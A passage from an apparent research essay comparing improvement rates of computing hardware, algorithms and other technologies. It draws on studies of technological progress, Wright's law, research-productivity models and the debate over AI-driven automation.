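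| Steam power per pound of coal | 1769–1860s | 6-fold | 1.9% |
| Light per hour's wage | 1800–1992 | 45,000-fold | 5.7% |

Electricity improved at a similar rate. Nordhaus notes that its price relative to wages fell by 6 percent a year in the half-century after its introduction, compared with 47 percent a year for computing after the Second World War. Both figures are logarithmic rates.

One reason for the difference is that these older machines had physical products. A pound of yarn has to weigh a pound, and lifting a given weight of water takes a fixed amount of energy. A number has no required physical size, so a smaller transistor can represent it as well as a larger one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adding machines also worked with numbers.

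### Calculation before the computer

Blaise Pascal built a calculator in 1642, but Nordhaus estimates that people made fewer than 100 working calculators before 1800. The arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820, was the first to sell in large numbers, though only about 500 had sold by 1865. It was the size of an upright piano, and when Nordhaus tried a version of it, he gave up after an hour without completing an addition.

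Offices began to buy calculators in quantity after inventors developed practical keyboard machines in the 1880s. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculators in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to add up a set of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine, which is six times as fast. Nordhaus estimates that a champion using the abacus, a much older tool, could calculate about four and a half times as fast as by hand. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Ordinary abacus users were probably much slower, since the lowest licensed grade required them to calculate only about 10 percent faster than by hand.

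The Jacquard loom of 1804 used punched cards to control weaving patterns. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002) describes how Herman Hollerith adapted the cards for the 1890 US census. Clerks punched each person's details into a card, and an operator pressed a grid of metal pins onto it. Pins that passed through holes completed electrical circuits, which advanced mechanical counters. In an 1889 test the machine handled 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. No other method could count people by category so fast, but the machine could not subtract, multiply or divide.

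For the typical machine of each period, Nordhaus gives the following figures, with the first two columns converted here so that hand calculation equals 1:

| Period | Speed | Calculation per hour's wage | Cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 88 | 25,000 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 3,900 | 180,000 |

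The ninefold gain per hour's wage by 1900–1939 fits Nordhaus's summary of perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war. A tenfold gain over a century averages 2.3 percent a year, slower than weaving. The early data are rough, and estimates for these machines differ by up to a factor of three, but even a thirtyfold gain would average only 3.5 percent a year.

### The break in the 1940s

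Nordhaus's statistical test places the break in 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Before 1945, the computation a dollar could buy grew by less than 1 percent a year on his fitted trend. Over the next decade it grew by 57 percent a year.

Mechanical calculators were slow partly because wheels and levers take time to move, and partly because someone had to key in every number. Vacuum tubes solved the first problem by switching currents with no moving parts. Stored programs solved much of the second, because a computer that holds its instructions in memory can carry out millions of steps without human intervention. A faster adding machine would still have been limited by how quickly its operator could key in numbers, just as a faster loom was limited by how quickly its weaver could work.

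Stored programs also made algorithms easier to improve. The circuits and counters in Hollerith's machine could only count, and a better procedure might have required a different machine. Once the procedure was a program, people could change it without rebuilding the computer, and copy it to other computers. The same invention therefore allowed rapid progress in both hardware and algorithms, which helps explain why that progress could begin at about the same time in both, but not why their later rates should be similar.

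A common cause would have to explain why progress in the same basic task sped up in the 1940s. Riedel's candidates included the speed of communication, individual learning and economic growth, but none of these sped up nearly as much in that decade as computing did. Wartime research spending may explain the timing, but rapid progress continued for six decades after the war. Hanson's suggestion that the cause is digital technology is also too broad, because adding machines and punched cards were already digital. They represented numbers by the distinct positions of wheels and holes. The machines that improved so quickly were also electronic and programmable.

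### Whether AI continues past automation

Riedel and Barnett drew different lessons from this history in their 2023 exchange. Riedel pointed out that people had been automating mechanical tasks for centuries and information processing for decades, and asked why Barnett treated AI separately. If AI was defined as a collection of uses that mostly had not happened yet, it offered no data for a forecast.

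Barnett answered that earlier inventors had usually found narrow tools that made one kind of work more efficient without replacing people in many others. Even the most general technologies were narrow compared with human resourcefulness. A sufficiently large AI model, however, might learn almost any job with a little cheap extra training, and so replace labour in nearly all tasks at once. Barnett compared this with human population growth, which seems to have accelerated productivity growth in the past. He had some sympathy for Riedel's view, though, and it was one reason his forecast allowed that AI might take many more decades.

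The older machines mostly fit Barnett's description, and they left people plenty to do. Bessen (2015) writes that power looms automated 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth, though his 25-fold figure implies 96 percent. The number of factory weavers still grew, because people bought far more cloth once it was cheaper. Cash machines had a similar effect. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, which nearly made up the difference.

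These cases do not refute Barnett's argument. Higher demand created jobs for weavers and tellers because machines could not do the remaining tasks. If a general model could do those tasks too, higher demand would mostly create more work for the model.

The history of steam supports Riedel better, because steam power was useful in many industries but took a long time to matter. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that it contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Computers also spread slowly through the economy. By Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3 percent in 2000. AI may spread faster, since people can use a new model through computers they already own.

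Evidence about what general models can do has changed quickly since the exchange. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These results support Barnett's claim that AI is more general than earlier tools, since no loom or tabulator could have been used for such a range of work.

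They are still far from full automation, even of work done on a computer. If every project took a person the same time and the AI's successes needed no checking, people would still have to do 58.7 percent of the projects, so each hour of human work would yield 1.7 times as much as before. By Bessen's figure, the power loom cut the labour needed to weave cloth to 2 percent of what it had been, a 50-fold gain, but only in weaving. For AI to save as much labour across freelance work, it would have to succeed on 98 percent of projects. Even then, businesses might take years to reorganise around it. Handloom weavers remained the majority for nearly half a century after Cartwright's patent, although much of that delay was due to the poor quality of the early looms.

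## Improvement rates across many technologies

In 2023 Barnett objected that a factor common to all innovation should have made other technologies improve as fast as computing. Spinning and lighting never improved nearly that fast, but two old industries are a small sample. Researchers have also measured progress in dozens of modern technologies and predicted improvement rates for well over a thousand more.

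### Information compared with energy

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compared technologies for storing, moving and transforming information and energy. Transforming information means calculating, and transforming energy mostly means turning fuel or electricity into motion. They fitted exponential trends to the best performance at each date, in most cases since the nineteenth century.

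| Task | Information | Gain per year | Energy | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Data per unit of volume | 20.8% | Energy per litre | 3.7% |
| Store | Data per dollar | 26.2% | Energy per dollar | 3.1% |
| Move | Bandwidth | 18.9% | Power × distance | 13.2% |
| Move | Bandwidth, adjusted for cable length and cost | 19.1% | Power × distance, per dollar | 4.3% |
| Transform | Calculations per second | 36.8% | Power per litre of engine | 4.6% |
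| Transform | Calculations per second per dollar | 30.9% | Power per dollar | 6.4% |

Information technology improved between 1.4 and 8.5 times as fast as energy technology on these measures. The six rates for information are within a factor of two of one another, although storage devices, cables and processors are very different products. Computing therefore has other matches like the one between hardware and algorithms that surprised Hanson.

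These are averages over very long periods, and progress was not steady. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the six information series and rejected a constant growth rate for all of them. Doubling times had shortened, which agrees with Nordhaus's finding that progress suddenly accelerated in the 1940s.

Energy technologies also improved at quite different rates. The energy capacitors store per litre grew by 21.5 percent a year, slightly faster than data stored per unit of volume, though capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much energy as the best batteries. Belts, shafts and other mechanical means of moving power improved by only 0.7 percent a year.

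Koh and Magee prefer the engineering researcher Daniel Whitney's explanation for the gap, which is that engineers can develop the parts of an information system more independently than parts that carry power. Power-carrying parts have to match one another and withstand each other's heat, so changing one usually means changing several. Koh and Magee doubt the popular explanation that energy technology is older and has used up its easy gains, because most of their energy series show no slowdown in over a century. The exception is engine power per dollar, which has barely risen in 60 years, perhaps because manufacturers were also reducing noise, emissions and fuel use.

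Koh and Magee also reject self-fulfilling targets as a general cause of exponential progress. The chip industry had a roadmap, but nobody had plotted most of these trends before, so nobody was trying to keep up with them.

### The costs of 66 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows how much rates of improvement can differ within one economy. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. A watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

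The dataset covers yearly costs for 66 technologies, 13 of which showed no statistically significant improvement. The table lists some of the other 53, with their logarithmic rates converted into how much more a dollar buys each year.

| Technology | Years of data | Gain per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 132% |
| Hard disks | 20 | 79% |
| Transistors | 38 | 65% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 57% |
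| Laser diodes | 13 | 43% |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 13% |
| Solar modules | 34 | 11% |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% |

Farmer and Lafond modelled each technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y (this year) = y (last year) + μ + n

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from the previous year's cost and not from a fixed trend line. For transistors μ is −0.50 and a typical shock is 0.24. Over ten years the expected fall in cost is e^5, or about 150-fold. Ten independent shocks typically add up to 0.24 × √10, or 0.76, so about two times in three the actual fall would be between 70-fold and 320-fold.

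Random shocks of this size make forecasts uncertain, but they are too small to explain why some technologies improve so much faster than others. Averaged over 38 years, they would typically shift the measured rate for transistors by about 0.04, while the rates for transistors and solar modules differ by 0.40.

The hardware rates are again fairly close together. Farmer and Lafond point out that the physics of a hard disk has little to do with the density of transistors, although the two industries are linked because computers need both. Storage media show a similar pattern. According to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), magnetic tape improved by 24.6 percent a year per dollar and optical discs by 27.2 percent a year per unit of volume.

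Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, so their list has many chemicals and few of the products people use every day. Unit costs also don't reflect improvements in quality. By this measure, black-and-white televisions improved by only 7 percent a year, but the sets also got better.

### Rates predicted from patents

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover almost everything people patent. They sorted 5.1 million US patents by pairing American patent classes with international ones, and treated each pair with at least 100 patents as a technology. This produced 1,757 technologies covering 97 percent of the patents.

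Nobody has measured performance for most of these technologies, so Singh and colleagues predicted their improvement rates from how central each technology's patents are in the citation network. A central patent lies on many of the citation chains that connect earlier inventions to later ones. They calibrated the prediction on 30 technologies with measured rates. In earlier work, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate.

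| Technology | Predicted rate per year |
|---|---|
| Network management for client-server programs | 228.8% |
| Engine-control software | 175.9% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Solid-state memory | 41.2% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% |

The average improvement rate is 19 percent a year, and 83 percent of the technologies improve by less than 25 percent a year. The 20 fastest all involve software. Singh and colleagues estimated that integrated circuits improve by 36.5 percent a year and found only 201 technologies that improve faster. Those 201 include 61 percent of the technologies in computing and communications, but only about 6 percent of all other technologies.

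The highest predictions are hard to believe. The rates compound continuously, so 36.5 percent means a doubling every 1.9 years, close to Moore's law, but 228.8 percent means an almost tenfold improvement every year. The measured rates reached only about 65 percent, so the software figures are extrapolations far beyond the data. They also differ from the rates of algorithmic progress that Sherry and Thompson measured, because the method doesn't hold hardware constant. A network program that runs better on a faster machine might count as improved software.

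A single rate for each technology can also go out of date, and the patent data end in 2015. AI chips kept improving at the same pace until 2025, but between 2015 and 2022 CPU computation per dollar grew at only about the rate predicted for candles.

Differences in research effort do not seem to explain why some technologies improve faster than others. The number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of effort, accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in predicted rates. This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' finding that chip makers needed far more researchers to keep up their pace, because more effort may speed up progress in one technology without matching the pace of another that is inherently easier to improve.

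A factor common to all innovation cannot fully explain why computing has improved so fast. Makers of chips, chemicals and candles worked in the same economy and had the same means of communication, yet their products improved at very different rates. The cause could still be a factor specific to information technology, or a general factor that affects some technologies more than others. There are theories of how a general factor might do this.

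### Why some designs improve faster

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes invention as trial and error. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of the affected parts falls.

Suppose each new version of a part has a random cost between 0 and 1. If a part can be changed alone, the chance that a new version is cheaper equals the part's present cost, so at a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds. If three parts have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than the present total, C, and the chance of this is C³/6. One attempt in six succeeds when the total is 1, but only one in 6,000 when it is 0.1.

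A tenfold fall in cost therefore makes the next improvement ten times rarer for the single part and 1,000 times rarer for the three linked parts. In the long run, the cost after t attempts is proportional to

1 / t^(1/(γd))

where d is the number of parts that change together and γ measures how hard it is to improve one part (here γ = 1). Twice as many attempts halve the cost of the single part, but reduce the cost of the three linked parts by only 21 percent.

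Products with more linked parts could improve more slowly even if inventors in every field worked equally hard. If inventors everywhere made 41 percent more attempts at improvement each year, a dollar would buy 41 percent more of a single-part product annually, but only 12 percent more of a product with three linked parts.

The total number of parts makes no difference to the long-run rate of improvement. A chip with billions of transistors can improve quickly as long as designers can change some of them without disturbing many others. If a few parts are much harder to change than the rest, they eventually account for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional large steps separated by long pauses. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* used patent data to test how links between parts affect improvement, and found that they slow it.

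Technologies also improve at unequal rates because they respond differently to changes in size, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016). Making a combustion engine 10 percent larger in every dimension raises its power per litre by at most 10 percent. A chip's calculations per second per unit of volume are proportional to 1/size³, where size is that of its features, so making the features 10 percent smaller raises this measure by 37 percent.

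In this model all technologies draw on one pool of ideas, which grows as inventors combine old ideas into new ones. The rate of improvement is

rate = K × A / d

where K is the growth rate of the pool, A is the power of size that determines performance (ignoring its sign), and d is again the number of parts that change together. Suppose inventors pair up all the ideas each year and a quarter of the pairs yield a new one. The pool then grows by 12.5 percent a year, so K is 0.118. A technology with A = 3 and d = 1 improves by 42 percent a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 2 by 6 percent. The first figure is close to Moore's law, but this is no evidence for the model, since Basnet and Magee chose the success rate of a quarter for convenience.

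The evidence for the model is suggestive but limited. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and the difference in A explains a factor of about three. Linked parts would have to explain the remaining factor of 2.3. The model also predicts that a faster technology should have proportionally larger random shocks, because the same multiplier acts on both the growth of the pool and its irregularities. Farmer and Lafond found larger shocks in faster technologies. But the model assumes that inventors everywhere can use a new idea at once, and that they make more attempts as the pool grows, without which progress would not be exponential.

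The model works better as an answer to Barnett's objection than as an explanation of why algorithms should improve as fast as hardware. Programmers can often replace one routine without touching the rest of a program, so d may be small for algorithms as well as chips. But an algorithm has no physical size to shrink, and the theory gives no reason to expect an algorithm's A to be near 3. The enormous differences among Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families suggest that no single value of A would fit them all.

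### Wright's law and growing demand

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. Wright's law is

cost = c × N^(−w)

where N is the number made so far, c is the cost of the first one, and w sets the speed of the decline. A typical w is 0.32, which makes the 200th unit 20 percent cheaper than the 100th. People usually explain this by experience, since workers and engineers find better methods as they make more. On this view progress depends on production, whereas an exponential trend in time, such as Moore's law, makes no mention of production.

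The two are nevertheless hard to tell apart. If N grows exponentially at a rate g, then N^(−w) shrinks exponentially at a rate wg, so cost falls by the same percentage every year. For example, the cost of solar modules fell by about 10 percent a year while output doubled roughly every three years, so the same data also fit a fall of about 26 percent with each doubling. The predictions would differ only if the growth rate of output changed. If output began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 18 percent a year, while the time trend would still predict 10 percent.

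Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies, using earlier data to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, but the time trend was nearly as accurate. Output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so they had too few exceptions to distinguish between the two. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

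War production provides a better test, because governments ordered far more weapons for reasons mostly unrelated to falling costs. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lafond and others of military products in the Second World War, which attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated production and to a separate trend over time. Experience therefore seems to lower costs, but it may explain only about half of the decline.

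Growing demand for computing could explain why several kinds of hardware improved at similar rates. People who buy more computers also need more processors, memory and disks. If output of all three grows at a similar rate g, and each has a similar w, their costs will fall at similar rates. Candle makers would see no such gains, because demand for candles has not grown in the same way. Barnett's objection does not apply to this kind of common driver. But people also buy more computing because it is cheaper, so some of the growth in output must be a result of progress instead of its cause.

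Wright's law applies less clearly to algorithms, since copying a program costs almost nothing and the number of copies is a poor measure of experience. A better equivalent of N might be the number of attempts to improve a method. More demand for computing could increase that number by bringing developers more customers, money and difficult problems to test their programs on, as airlines did for optimization software. In that case, algorithms should improve fastest where their commercial use grows fastest, unless they are already near their theoretical limits. Even then, algorithms would improve about as fast as hardware only if w × g happened to be similar for both.

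## Testing the proposed explanations

Anyone who wants to explain why hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates has to fit six findings:

- Both improved far faster than most technologies. The computation a dollar buys grew by about 41 percent a year over the long run, while 83 percent of patented technologies probably improve by less than 25 percent.
- In the best-studied fields the two rates were roughly alike. Algorithms for optimization, SAT and chess mostly improved at between 0.6 and 1.7 times the hardware rate.
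- Individual problems varied enormously, and nearly half of the textbook algorithm families hardly improved.
- Rapid progress in computing began abruptly in the 1940s.
- Chip makers needed about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to stay on trend.
- Many algorithmic gains depend on scale, especially in the training of neural networks.

A candidate can account for some of these and not others.

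### From research effort to a rate of progress

Economists often model research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it to study progress in software. Let A be the level of a technology, such as calculations per dollar for hardware, or the results an algorithm delivers per operation. If R is research effort, then

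growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, twice the effort makes progress 41 percent faster. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. With β = 0.6, each doubling of A slows progress by 34 percent unless effort grows.

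Progress is steady only if the right-hand side stays constant, so R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If effort grows at a rate g_R and the technology at a rate g, then R^λ grows at λg_R and A^β grows at βg. Setting these equal gives

g = λ × g_R / β

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, or how many percent the technology gains in the long run for each percent of growth in effort. An 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014 is 6.7 percent a year. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so the return was about 5. (These are continuous rates, as are the others in this model. At 35 percent, a quantity doubles in two years.)

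Researchers who work on algorithms have two inputs that grow at very different speeds. Let L be the number of researchers and C the compute they use for experiments:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × C^α × A^(−β)

Now L^λ × C^α grows at λg_L + αg_C. For steady progress this has to equal βg, so

g = (λ × g_L + α × g_C) / β

Suppose α and λ are both 0.5, β is 0.6, compute grows by 35 percent a year and the number of researchers grows by 5 percent. Algorithms then improve by (0.025 + 0.175) / 0.6, or 33 percent a year, nearly as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, algorithmic improvement falls to 19 percent a year.

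Hardware drives algorithms in this example, since compute supplies seven-eighths of the growth. But the rates match only because of the numbers chosen. Setting g equal to g_C shows what an exact match requires:

β = α + λ × g_L / g_C

In this example, the required β is 0.57. The model includes no reason for β to be close to this value, because β depends on how quickly good ideas run out, while α depends on how much experiments help. With a β of 0.3, algorithms would improve by 67 percent a year, and with a β of 1.2, by 17 percent. A hardware-led explanation therefore also depends on a coincidence, though a fairly small one if agreement within Hanson's factor of two is enough, since any β from 0.29 to 1.14 would then work.

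The model also implies that algorithmic progress would slow only gradually if compute grew more slowly, because researchers would keep the compute they already have. In the example, five years after compute growth halved, algorithms would still improve by 25 percent a year. After ten years, they would improve by 22 percent a year.

### Estimates of the returns

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated λ and α from 136 computer-vision results published between 2012 and 2021. For each result, they recorded the improvement over the standard models of the time, the compute used in training, and the human capital of the research team. To measure human capital, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' records. When they pooled their two vision tasks, α was 0.15 to 0.18, so doubling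 the compute went with 11 to 13 percent faster progress. λ was 0.28 to 0.30, so doubling the human capital went with 21 to 23 percent faster progress.

These figures probably overstate how much compute helps people find better algorithms. Besiroglu and his co-authors measured accuracy, and a bigger training run can raise accuracy even if the algorithm stays the same.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) based their exponents on the share of value added that American research companies pay in wages and benefits. That share is about 80 percent, which under standard assumptions about competitive markets gives a λ of 0.8 for researchers and an α of 0.2 for compute. With that α, a doubling of compute every two years would by itself double output every ten. AI papers and patents did double about every ten years, but growth in the number of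 researchers should have made them double faster. Using scales they constructed, Douglas and Verstyuk found that benchmark results and chess ratings doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing may have risen. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, went from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

The exponents are useful for testing how much the worked example depends on its assumptions, although none of these outputs is a reduction in the operations needed for a fixed result, and the payroll method has no β. The table keeps β at 0.6 and researcher growth at 5 percent.

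| Source of exponents | λ | α | Growth if compute grows 35% | Growth if compute grows 17.5% | β needed for equal rates (compute at 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 19% | 0.57 |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18% | 13% | 0.31 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.15 | 11% | 7% | 0.19 |

With either set of estimated exponents, algorithms would keep up with compute only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew much more slowly than the example assumes.

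Erdil and his co-authors estimated the return λ/β directly. They measured research effort in most fields by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, and for the chess program Stockfish by counting the tests its developers ran each day. The growth of effort in the vision, SAT and linear-programming rows below follows from their figures, and the chip row uses the estimate from Bloom and colleagues.

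| Field | Progress per year | Growth of effort per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% | 23% | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 11% | 7% | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 92% | 64% | 1.4 |
| SAT | 35% | 8% | 3.5 |
| Chips | 35% | 7% | 5 |

Erdil and colleagues calculated the SAT row by combining a two-year doubling time for hardware with the finding that SAT algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, so the row can't be used as evidence that algorithms match hardware. The other estimates are very uncertain. For linear programming, the 90 percent range is 0.2 to 3.1.

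Dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort can also mislead. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4, three times the estimate from the full model. The error can be larger when the calculation omits a second research input. In the worked example, algorithms improve by 33 percent a year and the number of researchers grows by 5 percent, which suggests a return of 6.7. The actual λ/β is only 0.83, and the difference comes from growth in compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a similar reason to think that existing estimates for AI are too high, since compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover.

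It is not certain that more researchers caused the progress. Erdil and his co-authors reanalysed the data Bloom and colleagues used for the whole American economy. Effort and productivity had risen so smoothly together that 67 annual figures gave about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that effort made no difference. They think the estimates for individual industries are open to similar criticism.

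*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI companies' research effort as an average of its inputs, weighted by spending. It cites estimates that staff grows two- to threefold a year, that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share holds for all research spending, effort grows about threefold a year. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year then implies a return of about 1, and tenfold progress implies a return of about 2. So AI algorithms may be keeping pace with the companies' research budgets, which have grown much faster than chips have improved.

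### Hardware as the cause of algorithmic progress

Better hardware could speed up algorithmic progress by letting researchers run more experiments. The chess program Stockfish provides the most direct evidence, because its developers test each proposed change by playing large numbers of games on a network of computers. The estimated λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests is associated with 31 percent faster progress, and a result this strong would be unlikely if the two were unrelated (p = 0.004). This does not prove that the tests caused the progress, since people may run more of them when the program is improving quickly for other reasons.

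This version accounts well for several of the six findings. It explains how algorithms could improve as fast as hardware, and why they could not have done so before the 1940s. It also allows for variation, since a field where people work with pencil and paper gains little from faster machines. It is weaker at explaining why the two rates match, which depends on the exponents, and it does not explain why hardware improved so fast. Researchers can also discover a good deal with little compute, as they did with the AI innovations that needed no more than eight H100s.

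Hardware could also lead by making known methods worth using. One of Hanson's readers argued that programmers have better algorithms now "entirely because we finally need them". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory in language models by letting parts of a transformer share stored information about earlier words. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. But layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a standard range, already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016.

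Swap experiments can test this idea. If high overhead was all that had held the newer methods back, new programs should do no better than old ones on an old machine, but in the SAT experiment they solved more than twice as many problems. The new programs would already have been useful in 1999, but someone still had to invent them. The wait for larger machines explains much more of the progress in neural networks, where *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of 22,000-fold but finds less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

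### Hanson's predictions

In 2013, Hanson drew two predictions from the hardware explanation. Serial hardware, which carries out one step after another, had already stopped getting much faster, while parallel hardware was still improving. He therefore expected parallel algorithms to keep improving as before and serial algorithms to improve more slowly. He also expected progress in algorithms to slow by a comparable amount once progress in parallel hardware slowed too. He thought the slowdown in parallel hardware would come when power limits forced engineers to adopt reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information.

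The forecast for parallel algorithms was right. Neural networks run on highly parallel chips, and their training efficiency kept improving quickly. Linear programming also gained a new family of methods suited to GPUs.

The forecast for serial algorithms did less well:

- Linear programming fits it best. Its algorithms doubled in speed every 1.4 years between 1988 and 2004, but only every 6.3 years between about 2001 and 2020. The hardware doubling time for these programs went from 1.5 to 4.6 years.
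- Mixed-integer programming slowed much less. In Bixby's chained tests its doubling time rose from 1.1 years before 2007 to 1.5 years between 2009 and 2017.
- SAT solvers kept improving until at least 2022, though most of them use one core at a time.
- Stockfish's algorithms doubled in efficiency every 1.6 years between 2013 and 2021. It can use several cores, so it is not a clean test.

The failed predictions count mainly against the idea that faster machines make known methods worthwhile. Although a serial program cannot use a thousand cores, its developers can use them to test a thousand versions of it at once. Experiments could therefore keep getting easier to run for both serial and parallel algorithms, so the idea that faster machines help through experiments gives little reason to expect serial algorithms to fall behind. The delay in the research model does not explain the failed forecast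 either, because clock speeds levelled off around 2005 and most of a slowdown should have been visible by 2020.

Nobody can test the second prediction until hardware progress slows, and performance per dollar for AI chips was still growing by 41 percent a year in 2025.

Hanson also thought that, if hardware leads, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because the algorithms would come anyway, if a little later. In the research model, whether hardware is the better choice depends on the exponents and on costs. An extra percentage point of growth in compute raises algorithmic growth by α/β points, and an extra point of growth in researchers raises it by λ/β points. With the exponents from computer vision, the extra researchers would raise algorithmic growth almost twice as much as the extra compute, although an extra percent of researchers may cost more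 than an extra percent of compute.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware also affects which algorithms people pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, which have many layers. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. But training these networks consists largely of matrix multiplication, which was slow on ordinary processors because they spent too much time moving numbers to and from memory. Deep networks became popular only after researchers began training them on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

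A promising idea can look like a failure for decades. Hooker expects this to get worse as companies design chips for particular uses. When she wrote, developing a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, and it paid off only if the chip's use lasted more than three years, so companies build for algorithms that already have customers. In 2019 two researchers described how hard it was to train capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, on chips built for ordinary neural networks.

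Hooker acknowledges that her argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Even if she is right, the hardware lottery explains the direction of algorithmic progress better than its speed. It may also add to the apparent match between hardware and algorithmic progress. People mostly develop and measure algorithms that suit the fastest-improving hardware, and chip makers then speed up the operations those algorithms use. The comparison therefore leaves out equally good ideas that need a different kind of machine.

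GPUs made deep learning practical, and chip makers then added tensor cores to speed it up, which makes it harder to say whether hardware or algorithms lead. Better algorithms have also helped hardware more directly, through chip design and lithography. But this cannot explain hardware progress in general, because chips were already improving rapidly before engineers relied on design software.

### Shared causes

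The digital explanation has some support, but only in part. Being digital probably makes rapid progress possible without determining its rate. Information technologies improve quickly as a group, and 61 percent of those in computing and communications may improve faster than integrated circuits, so a second fast-improving field is less surprising inside computing than outside it. But adding machines and punched cards were also digital, and they improved slowly for decades. Hanson himself asked whether there weren't plenty of digital technologies that lagged far behind. The textbook algorithms that hardly improved are an obvious example.

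Shared software tools explain less. One of Hanson's readers gave much of the credit to specialised programming languages and to compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions. Such tools save researchers' time, so in the model they act like extra researchers. In chip design, better software and modelling methods raised productivity by about 8 percent a year. If tools helped algorithm researchers by the same amount, the worked example's growth rate would rise by 6 or 7 percentage points, only a fifth of the total. The same tools would also raise hardware's rate by a different amount unless λ/β were the same for both.

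Growing demand is the most plausible shared cause, because it increases funding for research on both. Erdil's *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* shows how this could produce similar rates of improvement. Suppose a company divides one research budget between two ways of improving its product. It makes the most progress when an extra dollar would do equal good in either. In steady growth, the two shares of the budget then stay constant, so spending on each grows at the same rate as the whole budget, g. By the formula above, the rate of progress in each is g × λ/β, with its own λ and β. The two rates are equal if the returns to research are equal.

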